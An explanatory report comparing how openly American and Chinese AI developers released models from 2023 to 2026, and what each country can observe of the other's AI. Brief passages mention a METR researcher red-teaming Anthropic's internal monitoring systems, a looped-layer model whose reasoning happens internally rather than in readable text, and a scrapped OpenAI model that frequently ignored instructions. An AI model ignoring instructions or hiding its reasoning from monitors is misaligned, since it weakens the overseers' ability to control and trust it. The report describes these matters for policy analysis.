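# How open American and Chinese AI developers were from 2023 to 2026, and what each country could see of the other

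## Open weights, closed models and what a rival can see

Most of the strongest general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, come from companies in the United States and China. Some companies put their trained models on the internet for anyone to download. Others keep them on their own machines and sell access, and some of the most capable models are used only inside the company that built them. These choices mainly affect price and convenience for customers, but they also partly determine what each country's government and researchers can learn about the other country's AI. In 2023 the strongest downloadable models were American. By 2026 most of them were Chinese, and Meta, once the main American company to give its models away, had launched a closed model as its flagship, the most capable it had announced. Whether China has become the easier country to see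 into depends on what "open" covers and what an observer wants to know.

### Forms of release

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who has the weights avoids that cost and can run the model on their own computers or train it further for their own purposes.

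An open-weight model is a model whose weights anyone may download, usually without the training data or training code. The release is irreversible because removing the file from a website does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. Not everyone who downloads a model can run it, since the largest ones need far more computing power than a household or small laboratory owns.

An open-source model, in the strict sense, comes with more than its weights. The Open Source AI Definition, from the Open Source Initiative, a body that maintains definitions of open-source software, requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The licence must let anyone use, study, modify and share the system. Few famous models qualify. Meta's Llama models, for example,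 have restrictive licences and lack training code, so Bengio and colleagues do not count them as open source. Officials and firms often call open-weight models "open source" too, so readers of their documents have to check which kind they mean.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and outsiders can use the model only as a service, if at all. They may type into an app, or their own software may send requests through an API, the interface to a model running on the developer's machines. Some APIs also let customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples) without holding the weights. A withheld model exists inside a company or state body but is not offered to the public. Solaiman (2023) placed these options on one scale in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, and noted that people outside a small group within the developer may not know that a system at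 the closed end exists.

| Form of release | What outsiders get | Example | Who gives the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | No use of the model, at most an announcement or a paper | Flamingo (Google) | Bengio and colleagues |
| Closed, through an app | Prompts and answers in the developer's own product | Midjourney v7, an image generator | Bengio and colleagues |
| Closed, through an API | Requests from the customer's own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | Bengio and colleagues |
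| Open-weight | The weights, to run and alter at will | DeepSeek R1 | Bengio and colleagues |
| Open-source | Weights, code and training data | GPT-Neo (EleutherAI, a research collective) | Solaiman |

One company can appear in several rows of such a table. Alibaba's Qwen series is among the most downloaded open-weight families in the world, yet *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson, November 2026) reported that Alibaba had unveiled the latest Qwen flagship without its weights. Anthropic sells access to many of its models but limits Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which use it for defensive security work. "Open" therefore describes a particular release, and is only an approximation when applied to a company and a rougher one when applied to a country.

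### Four levels of observation

Observability means how well people in one country can establish what AI systems in the other can do. The closest existing work concerns auditors, who try to establish the same thing with the developer's permission. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguished black-box access (sending queries and studying the outputs), white-box access (holding the weights) and outside-the-box access (seeing documentation, code, data and the results of internal tests). The last category ranges from a short published summary to the full records of a training run. An invited auditor may get both, but a rival gets the summary and almost never sees the records, so it makes sense here to split that category in two, which gives four levels.

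The easiest level of access is reading what a developer publishes, including technical papers, benchmark scores, and system cards, which are the developer's own reports on a model's capabilities, risks and tests. Readers can learn about models that outsiders can't use and methods that querying wouldn't reveal. But they can't see what the developer leaves out, and they have no independent check on the rest. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen developers on 100 indicators of disclosure and found that none adequately discloses how far its training data overlap with the tests it reports. A high published score may therefore be partly due to test questions that were in the model's training data.

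Querying a model lets outsiders observe its behaviour directly instead of relying on the developer's description. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least this access, because the results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. But the range of possible inputs is far too large to cover, so an ability or flaw that no prompt draws out stays hidden. Observers also cannot easily tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter in front of it. A rival faces a further drawback, because the developer runs the machines, can log who asks what, and can cut off a customer or a whole country. Queries occasionally reveal more than the developer intended. Solaiman recalls that outsiders worked out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models through the API.

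Observers who run a model's weights themselves can test it without the developer's supervision, as often as their hardware allows, and examine the computations inside it. They can also fine-tune it, which Casper and colleagues regard as a way to find harmful capabilities that ordinary prompting does not bring out. They can see the model's size and structure, but not how the developer arrived at it. The weights do not include the training data, the code or the abandoned attempts, nor any filters and tools the company adds to the model in its own product.

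Access to a developer's training and internal use would fill most of these gaps. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists examples of what outsiders currently lack: how in-house models relate to the public ones, how much computing power they use, how long they work without human steering, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Some outsiders get partial access. A researcher at METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given non-public versions of their safety filters to two government testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Even inside access has limits, because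 developers themselves often cannot predict what a model will be able to do.

None of those arrangements operates between the United States and China. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists ways to check compliance with a possible treaty, including some that a state could use without the other's consent: satellite and thermal imaging, monitoring of electricity use, customs data, financial intelligence, and insiders willing to talk. Apart from the insiders, these methods detect buildings, chips and money. They can suggest how large a training effort is, but reveal little about what the resulting model can do. Interviews, audits of training records and code reviews would reveal more about the model, but they require the other state to let inspectors in.

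A higher level does not necessarily include the lower ones. Someone who has a model's weights but no paper may know less about its training than someone who has read a good paper but never used the model.

### Openness and observability

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) distinguishes open models, whose weights are public, from transparent companies, which disclose significant information about their practices. On the 2025 index, the five developers with open flagship models scored higher on average than the eight with closed ones, but scores among the five varied widely. IBM and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to businesses, averaged 81 points out of 100, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models matter far more to the contest between the two countries, averaged 30. Meta published the weights of Llama 4 but no technical report.

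A developer can also publish details about a model without releasing it. Before any release of Mythos, Anthropic published detailed benchmark results and described a large jump in the model's ability to attack computer systems. A reader in Beijing could learn roughly what Mythos did well, on Anthropic's word, but could not try it.

Transparency in the index's sense also differs from observability, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a rival can see little. The index gives credit for disclosures about energy use, data workers and economic impact, which reveal little about capability. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives OpenAI and Google no points on its indicators for basic facts about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can establish those two facts directly, even if its developer has not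 disclosed them. DeepSeek can therefore disclose little as a company and still have a highly observable model.

A released model shows only the minimum its developer can build, and outsiders can't tell how much more capable its unreleased models are. One reason for a gap is distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. A researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to train a large model, keep it private, partly for fear that competitors would distill it, and distill it themselves into the cheaper models that they serve to customers. A developer may also remove some of a model's capabilities before releasing it. According to Ding and Anderson, Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, so tests of the released version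 would understate what Tencent knows how to build. If firms in one country hold back more than firms in the other, a comparison of the two countries' public models will give a wrong estimate of the gap between the countries, and the error won't be detectable from the comparison alone.

### The position in early 2023, and three possible answers

At the start of 2023 each country could see only part of the other's AI work. Solaiman found that large Western companies were moving towards closed release, with Google and DeepMind keeping the most systems fully closed and OpenAI allowing restricted access. Meta was more open. It had released the weights of its OPT-175B model and would soon follow with Llama. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) covered 26 large models from 2020 to 2022, many with published figures for size, hardware and training compute.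 It found only four that were publicly accessible in January 2023, and the developers of two of those asked applicants to state their background and intended use. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had announced WuDao 2.0 in 2021 as a model with 1.75 trillion parameters (weights), but no paper clearly described it, and the name turned out to cover a series of separate models. Chinese researchers could read American papers and run the models whose weights Meta released, but OpenAI did not offer its API in China.

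There are three possible answers to the question of which country can now see more of the other. One is that China has become the more observable country. In July 2026 Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* attributed practically all of the world's up-to-date open language models to Chinese laboratories. According to ChinaTalk (2026), users of a leading American model never see its structure, whereas most of China's leading developers publish theirs with the weights. On this view, an American laboratory can examine the internals of a strong Chinese model, while a Chinese laboratory can at best send queries to an American one. This argument holds only to the extent that Chinese firms release their best models. By that summer Alibaba and ByteDance were already keeping their top products closed, and in October Beijing proposed export licences for the most advanced models,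 including their weights.

Others would say that the United States is still easier to observe, because its closed developers publish more about what their models can do. This can be true of what a rival can learn by reading, even if it can learn more about China by running model weights, and the two then have to be weighed against each other. The transparency index only weakly supports the American case. American companies scored slightly higher than the rest in 2025, but mostly because of disclosures about matters such as usage policies. Companies that prepared their own reports for the index also scored considerably higher, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek prepared one. The argument that the United States is easier to observe therefore depends on the test results American companies publish and on how far outsiders have checked them.

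It is also possible that neither country can observe the other well, because the strongest systems are withheld. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that the public learns about a system's capabilities at or shortly after its release, but that it is unclear whether companies assess their internal systems in the same way. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear view in the 2026 interviews, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research in-house, and only a fifth expected public release. The interviewees also named forces that work against secrecy, including commercial pressure, leaks and the industry's habit of boasting. New laws may be of limited help. California now requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but these go confidentially to an American regulator and add nothing to what China can see.

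This last answer is hard to test, because if it is right, we should expect to lack evidence about hidden models. Some of the gap becomes known when a developer later announces a model and describes its history, but a model that is never announced leaves no such record. OpenAI reported that it had spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, so anyone judging the company by its public models during those months was out of date.

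## What American developers released, 2023–2026

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 only through its own app and API, and kept even the model's size secret. Less than three weeks earlier, Meta had announced a family of language models called Llama and published a paper on their sizes, structure and sources of training data. Over the next three years, most American developers took the same approach as OpenAI with their best models. Meta was the main exception until April 2026, when it closed its flagship model too. By October, it was giving away one very large model while selling access to a better one.

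Every public release has a date, a licence and, if the weights are open, a size that anyone can check in the files, usually given as the number of parameters. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", in which part of the network consists of many sub-networks and only a few of them run for each token (a word or piece of a word). These models have two parameter counts. The total determines how much memory a user needs, and the number of active parameters, those used for each token, largely determines how much computation each token takes.

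### Meta's Llama models, 2023–2025

The first Llama models had 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Meta reported that the 13-billion version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on most tests. This made it attractive to people without a data centre. The licence allowed only non-commercial research, and Meta approved applicants case by case. About a week after the announcement, somebody posted a download link for the weights on the forum 4chan, and copies spread, so Meta could no longer control who had access to the model.

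Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, under a licence that allowed commercial use. The licence had two unusual conditions. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission from Meta, which affected only a few very large companies, including Tencent. Nobody could use the model's outputs to improve a rival language model. The licence did not exclude Chinese companies as such.

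Llama 3.1, released on 23 July 2024, was the high point of Meta's openness. Its largest version had 405 billion parameters, all active for every token, and was Meta's best model when it was released. Meta also relaxed its licence to let developers train other models on Llama's outputs, as long as they put "Llama" in the new model's name. The accompanying paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, disclosed far more than the weights alone could. It reported a training run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations on up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Foreign engineers could learn from it what training at that scale involved, including what went wrong.

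Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained the policy in a letter published the same day. He wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed platform, as Meta had depended on Apple's rules for mobile apps, and he expected outside developers to improve the models and build tools around them. He also said that giving the models away would not undercut Meta's revenue, because its business did not rely on selling access to them. He argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, because China is good at espionage, and would mostly deprive American start-ups and universities of them. The revenue argument depended on Meta's business at the time, and Meta has since begun to sell access to its models.

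Even in 2024, Meta released some models on stricter terms than others. Its *Releasing New AI Research Models to Accelerate Innovation at Scale* (2024) announced five research models a month before Llama 3.1. Meta released only "key components" of Chameleon, which takes in and produces both text and images, and limited them to research. It released code-writing models that predict several words at once under a similar non-commercial licence.

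In April 2025, Meta released two open-weight Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. Both are mixtures of experts with 17 billion active parameters, but Scout has 109 billion parameters in total and Maverick has 400 billion. Meta also described Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters (288 billion active). Behemoth was still in training, but Meta had already used it to teach the two smaller models and claimed that it beat OpenAI's GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics tests. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Meta had postponed Behemoth's release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Meta never published the weights, so outsiders have only its description of the model and the scores it reported.

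According to Fortune (2026), Meta later admitted that it had used specialised, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise its benchmark results, while the public version performed less well. The affair damaged Meta's reputation, but it also shows a benefit of open weights, since anyone who doubted the published results could test the public model.

### Muse: closed in April, partly open by October

Zuckerberg signalled a change in a July 2025 letter about what he called personal superintelligence. He wrote that such systems would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". By then he had formed a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, to rebuild the company's AI work.

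The division's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026 without its weights. It was available on Meta's website and in its app, and Meta gave selected customers a private preview of the API. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* called it Meta's first AI model without open weights, which is true of the language models Meta had released, though Meta had also kept Behemoth inside the company. Zuckerberg promised on launch day that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). The same article described the Llama models' reception as middling, so Meta had a commercial reason to change course as well as the safety reason in Zuckerberg's letter.

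Meta released Muse Glimmer, the first open Muse model, on 10 August 2026. Meta distilled the 30-billion-parameter model from Muse Spark. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reported that it fits on a home computer with a single consumer graphics card and that Meta released it under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that permits almost any use, including commercial use. The Llama models all had more restrictive licences.

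Zuckerberg published an essay of more than 6,000 words with the release. He argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and Fortune (2026) reported that he presented open models as critical to challenging Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported his complaint that American laboratories face more restrictions on training data than foreign ones. He opposed restricting Americans' access to foreign open models, defended distillation, and said that Meta's independent directors would gain power to approve the safety criteria for releases. In 2024 he had argued mainly from Meta's need for independence and the benefits of a shared platform. In 2026 he gave most prominence to Chinese competition and to requests for changes in American policy that would help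 Meta.

In the same announcement Meta promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that the release would come in "the next few weeks". It took a little over nine weeks, and Meta replaced the model before then. Newsbricks' *Meta Launches Muse Wonder AI Models With Advanced Coding* (2026) dates the launch of the replacements, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, to 12 October and quotes Zuckerberg calling them "a much larger and more advanced class of models". Three days later Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 under the name Muse Spark Open.

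Meta's new flagship models are closed. *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) offers them through Meta's API and its coding product, Muse Code, and does not mention weights. Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models* adds that the stronger Wonder Full has no public API and is open only to Muse Code subscribers, reportedly on plans that cost $50 or $200 a month. Developers pay $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for the base model. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that Meta could afford openness because it did not sell access to its models, a reason that no longer applies.

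Muse Spark Open is nevertheless a substantial release. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, making it about twice as large as the largest Llama model Meta published. Two high-end Apple desktop computers can hold the whole model in memory. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes tools for training it further on worked examples or by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

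However, Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training before publishing it, because open weights carry their own risks. The downloadable version therefore differs slightly from the Muse Spark 1.2 that customers had been using through the API, and its refusals may come from that training rather than a lack of ability.

Muse Spark Open's licence is more restrictive than Muse Glimmer's. A business with more than $20 million in annual revenue, counting its affiliates, must sign a separate agreement with Meta before it sells access to the model through an API, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. DeepSeek sets no such limit. Meta's condition protects it from cloud companies that would resell its work, but does little to limit what rivals can learn, because a laboratory can download and study the model without selling access to it.

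"Retreat" is therefore a fair word for April to August 2026, when Meta's best model was closed and no Muse model was open. It fits the months since less well. Muse Spark Open is larger than any Llama model Meta released, so Meta has not limited its open releases to small models. The timing has changed, however. In July 2024 Meta gave away its best model on the day it announced it, whereas in October 2026 it gave away its previous best, three days after a stronger one went on sale. Meta may have planned it that way, or the safety work on the open version may have taken longer than expected. When Meta made its promise in August, the model was still its flagship, which makes a delay somewhat more likely. One release does not establish a pattern, and what Meta does with the weights of Muse Wonder once it has a successor will be better evidence.

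### OpenAI and gpt-oss

OpenAI became somewhat more open in 2025. It had not published the weights of a language model since GPT-2 in 2019, and instead sold access to its better models. On 31 January 2025, eleven days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight reasoning model R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered a question on Reddit about publishing weights. He wrote that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, but that not everyone at the company agreed and it was not the company's highest priority.

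At the end of March Altman announced that an open-weight model would come within months. In June he delayed it until later in the summer, saying his researchers had done something unexpected that was worth the wait. In July he postponed it again, without setting a new date, because OpenAI wanted to run more safety tests before a release it could not take back.

OpenAI released the two models on 5 August 2025, the same day that Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish their weights, posted *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025). The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has 116.8 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for each token. The smaller, gpt-oss-20b, has about 21 billion, with 3.6 billion active. Ruiz and Patel, in *OpenAI's open-source models available on IBM watsonx.ai*, note that the larger model runs on a single H100 chip and that the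 smaller suits laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory. Both are under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has looser terms than Meta had attached to any Llama model.

OpenAI claimed that on its main reasoning tests gpt-oss-120b nearly matched o4-mini, a small closed reasoning model it had released less than four months before. The Vanguard's *OpenAI GPT OSS Open Model Release Marks Major Shift* repeats that comparison and also compares gpt-oss-20b with the older o3-mini. OpenAI's own figures for the larger model include 80.1 per cent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 97.9 per cent on the problems of a 2025 American mathematics competition.

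Both gpt-oss models handle only text. Ruiz and Patel point out that they come without content filters, so users have to add their own. OpenAI did not publish the training data or the "base" models, the versions from before it trained them to reason and follow instructions, so gpt-oss is open-weight but not strictly open-source. The models do show their full chain of reasoning, the text a model writes before its final answer. OpenAI had hidden this text in its closed reasoning models, partly to stop competitors from training on it. Outsiders could now read an OpenAI model's reasoning, though OpenAI had picked a model whose reasoning it was willing to show.

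Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5, its new flagship, as a closed model. The two launches make it fairly clear that the company's policy was to give away models close to its small paid ones and keep the best for its own services.

Altman told CNBC later that month that Chinese open models had been a factor in the decision, though not the only one. Without an American alternative, he said, the world would mostly build on Chinese models. The dates partly support him, since his remark about history came within two weeks of R1's release. But other motives would have led to the same decision. Some businesses and governments will not send their data to an outside company, so OpenAI could reach them only with a model they could run themselves. The US government was also encouraging American open models at the time, and it suited OpenAI to describe a commercial decision as a national one. Chinese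 competition probably affected the timing of the release more than the idea of releasing an open model.

OpenAI does not seem to have released a general-purpose successor to its gpt-oss models. In October 2025 it published gpt-oss-safeguard, two versions of those models further trained to sort content according to a written policy. OpenAI's own list of releases between 22 September and 4 November 2026 includes GPT-6 Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and an image generator, none of them described as open-weight. A July 2026 comparison of American open models still had gpt-oss-120b as OpenAI's entry. If no successor has appeared since, the newest general-purpose OpenAI model that a rival can download predates GPT-5.

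### Other American open models

The strongest American open-weight model in the summer of 2026 was Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded the company, which makes money by helping customers adapt models to their own tasks and so has a direct interest in models that customers can alter. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), published on 15 July, introduced the model, which has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. The company released the full weights. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, a 975B parameter model* reported a score of 41 on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, which combines results from many tests. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 38, Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 29 and gpt-oss-120b scored 24. Inkling was weak on facts, and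 the best Chinese open models still scored higher overall.

Thinking Machines used a Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate some of the training data for Inkling, the leading American open model in 2026. Three years earlier, Chinese firms had started their own models from Llama. Outsiders know about Kimi's role in Inkling because Thinking Machines disclosed it, and the weights alone would not have made this obvious.

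Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), dated 5 November, describes the first model of the company's second generation, a mid-sized model with 594 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. Its index score is 31, which the company says is far above the scores of its earlier models. The original Inkling had scored 41 in July, so the index must have changed its scale in between, and the July and November scores can't be compared. At first, customers could use the model only on the company's own platform, which left time to fix problems before the release became irreversible. Thinking Machines planned to publish the weights under Apache 2.0 the following week, after outside testers had looked for dangerous behaviour.

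On 21 November *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026) reported the release of a much smaller relative, Inkling 2 Mini, with open weights. It has 26.4 billion parameters, takes up about 20 gigabytes and runs on a laptop. Unusually, each token goes once through the first six and last six of its 24 layers but three times through the middle twelve, the equivalent of 48 layers in all. This gives the model more computation per token without more weights to store, but it also means that more of its reasoning happens internally, where nobody can read it as text. In a research version, raising the number of passes from one to three increased the length of tasks the model could solve without writing out its reasoning from 16 to 37 seconds, by the developer's measure. The company says that the written reasoning stayed readable and that tests for hidden harmful behaviour did not get noticeably worse. Those are its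 own results, but other researchers can examine the repeated layers because the weights are public.

Nvidia sells the chips on which most models run, so it gains when more people run models on their own machines. It has published the weights of its Nemotron 3 family and large parts of the training data and training recipes, which brings the family closer than most to open source in the strict sense. Google has released small Gemma models alongside its closed flagship Gemini models since February 2024. Elon Musk's xAI published the 314-billion-parameter Grok-1 under Apache 2.0 in March 2024. It published the weights of Grok 2.5 under a more restrictive licence in August 2025, when it already had newer models in service. Reflection AI, a start-up, raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open models at the frontier, but none of its models was among the four that The Decoder compared in July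 2026.

As of November 2026, Muse Spark Open has the best claim to be the strongest American open-weight model, though the claim is Meta's own and predates Inkling 2. Inkling 2 Mini is much smaller, and Thinking Machines says it leads only on some programming tests, among open models with fewer than 100 billion parameters. Inkling 2 Small is a more serious rival, but determining whether it is stronger than Muse Spark Open would require an independent test of both on the same version of an index.

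### The record in November 2026

The table gives each developer's most capable model on offer and its strongest open-weight release. It leaves out Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview.

| Developer | Most capable model on offer | Strongest open-weight model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 (on sale by October 2026), closed | None | Free Press Journal |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon (announced by October 2026), closed | Gemma 4 31B (by July 2026) | Free Press Journal; The Decoder |
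| Meta | Muse Wonder Full (12 October 2026), closed | Muse Spark Open (15 October 2026) | Newsbricks; Meta |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra (by July 2026), open-weight | The same model | The Decoder |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra (early September 2026), closed | gpt-oss-120b (5 August 2025) | Gulf News; Hugging Face |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Inkling 2 Small (5 November 2026), closed at launch | The same model if its weights followed as planned, otherwise Inkling (15 July 2026) | Thinking Machines Lab |

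For someone in China who wants to run American models, the gap between the two middle columns matters more than the number of open releases. The gap is one generation of models at Meta and thirteen months at OpenAI, which went from GPT-5 to GPT-6 in that time. Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model.

The dates don't measure that distance in ability. Parameter count is a poor guide to ability too, since Inkling 2 Small does better than the original Inkling with about three-fifths of the parameters. A release date also doesn't show when a model first existed. Meta had Muse Spark 1.2 in service for at least nine weeks before outsiders could download it, and had presumably tested it for some time before that.

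The record also leaves out abandoned models. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra because the model frequently ignored instructions. Outsiders know about Astra and Behemoth only because their developers chose to mention them.

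## What Chinese developers released, 2023–2026

On 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI launched GPT-4, the Beijing company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University published the weights of ChatGLM-6B. The model had 6.2 billion parameters, worked in Chinese and English, and in compressed form ran on an ordinary gaming graphics card, but it was far less capable than GPT-4. In November 2026 another Beijing company, Moonshot AI, gave away a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that it had put on sale less than two weeks earlier. Not all Chinese developers were this open. Some opened their best models only after DeepSeek had done so, Alibaba has alternated between opening and closing its own, and ByteDance, which runs the popular chatbot Doubao, has kept its best models closed.

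### Models on an American pattern, 2023–2024

Alibaba, an online retailer and large cloud-computing company, released Qwen-7B in August 2023. Companies could use it commercially without asking permission unless they had more than 100 million monthly users, a condition much like the one Meta had attached to Llama 2 two weeks earlier. A 72-billion-parameter version followed at the end of November. The Qwen2.5 series of September 2024 came in seven sizes, from half a billion to 72 billion parameters, most of them under Apache 2.0. The smaller sizes suited people with limited hardware, which helps explain why so many hobbyists and researchers based their own models on Qwen.

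01.AI, a start-up founded by former Google China head Kai-Fu Lee, released Yi-34B in November 2023. Developers who opened the files noticed that the model had Llama's structure with two components renamed, which outsiders could not have discovered in a closed model. 01.AI had trained the weights itself, and it agreed to restore the original names. In May 2024 the company released its next flagship, Yi-Large, without publishing its weights, and in 2025 it turned to selling business software built on DeepSeek's models.

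Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. The company's first general model, released that November with 67 billion parameters, also followed Llama's design closely. DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, departed from it. The new model was a mixture of experts with 236 billion parameters, 21 billion of them active, and it used less memory per user because it compressed the record a model keeps of text it has already processed. DeepSeek passed the savings on to customers, and within weeks ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their prices too. DeepSeek also published a paper explaining the method, which gave foreign engineers a Chinese design worth studying by the middle of 2024.

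### DeepSeek V3 and R1, winter 2024–2025

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per active parameter per token), the training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of what Meta had reported for its largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek calculated a cost of $5.6 million by multiplying 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which were made for China under American export rules, by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Many newspaper readers did not realise that this covers only the final training run and leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of chips. Outsiders could not work out the training hours from the weights, so they depended on DeepSeek's paper for that figure.

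DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It used reinforcement learning to train the base version of V3 to reason. It gave the model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, had it write several solutions to each, and adjusted the weights to make solutions that beat their average score more likely. A first version, R1-Zero, learned to reason at length from this process alone, but its text was hard to read and switched between languages. For R1 itself, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of readable worked examples, then applied reinforcement learning.

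OpenAI had announced a reasoning model, o1, four months earlier, but it hid the model's reasoning and did not explain the training in any detail. DeepSeek showed R1's reasoning and described how it trained the model. It released R1 under the MIT licence, a software licence with almost no conditions, and expressly allowed people to train other models on R1's outputs. It also released six smaller models, which it had made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. DeepSeek did not release the training data or the full training code.

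### The turn to open weights in 2025

*Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful AI models* (Yoon, March 2025) described a wave of free releases from Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent since DeepSeek's R1. Baidu, the search company, changed its position most visibly. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had argued in 2024 that closed models would stay ahead of open ones. Four weeks after R1, he told investors that Baidu had learned from DeepSeek that opening the best models helps their adoption. Baidu published its ERNIE 4.5 models at the end of June.

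Moonshot also changed course. In January 2025 it described its K1.5 model in a paper but did not publish the weights. It released Kimi K2 as an open model on 11 July, days after Baidu's release and one day before OpenAI postponed its own open model, according to TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model*. Moonshot also published the base version, which researchers prefer for some study and adaptation. OpenAI's gpt-oss release in August did not include one. The Decoder's *Kimi-K2 is the next open-weight AI milestone from China after Deepseek* reported that Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens with a new algorithm, MuonClip, which the company credited with preventing breakdowns during training.

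Other Chinese developers were already releasing models before DeepSeek's success with R1. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, published the 389-billion-parameter Hunyuan-Large in November 2024, two months before R1, under a licence that excluded users in the European Union. In June 2025 it added the 80-billion-parameter Hunyuan-A13B, which can answer easy questions quickly and reason at length about hard ones, according to The Decoder's *Tencent's open source model Hunyuan-A13B combines fast and slow reasoning*. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had been releasing small models since ChatGLM.

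The table lists the main open-weight release of 2025 from each of seven other developers. Several came from companies that few people outside China associated with AI, including Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars.

| Developer | Model | Date | Parameters (active) | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B-A22B | April 2025 | 235 billion (22 billion) | Apache 2.0 |
| Baidu | ERNIE 4.5, largest version | June 2025 | 424 billion (47 billion) | Apache 2.0 |
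| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | Modified MIT |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 355 billion (32 billion) | MIT |
| ByteDance | Seed-OSS-36B | August 2025 | 36 billion (all) | Apache 2.0 |
| MiniMax | M2 | October 2025 | 230 billion (10 billion) | MIT |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2-Flash | December 2025 | 309 billion (15 billion) | MIT |

Most of these licences are looser than any that Meta used for Llama. Moonshot's small modification of the MIT licence requires a company with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name Kimi K2 in its product, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records*. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have worried about American firms building on cheap Chinese models without admitting it.

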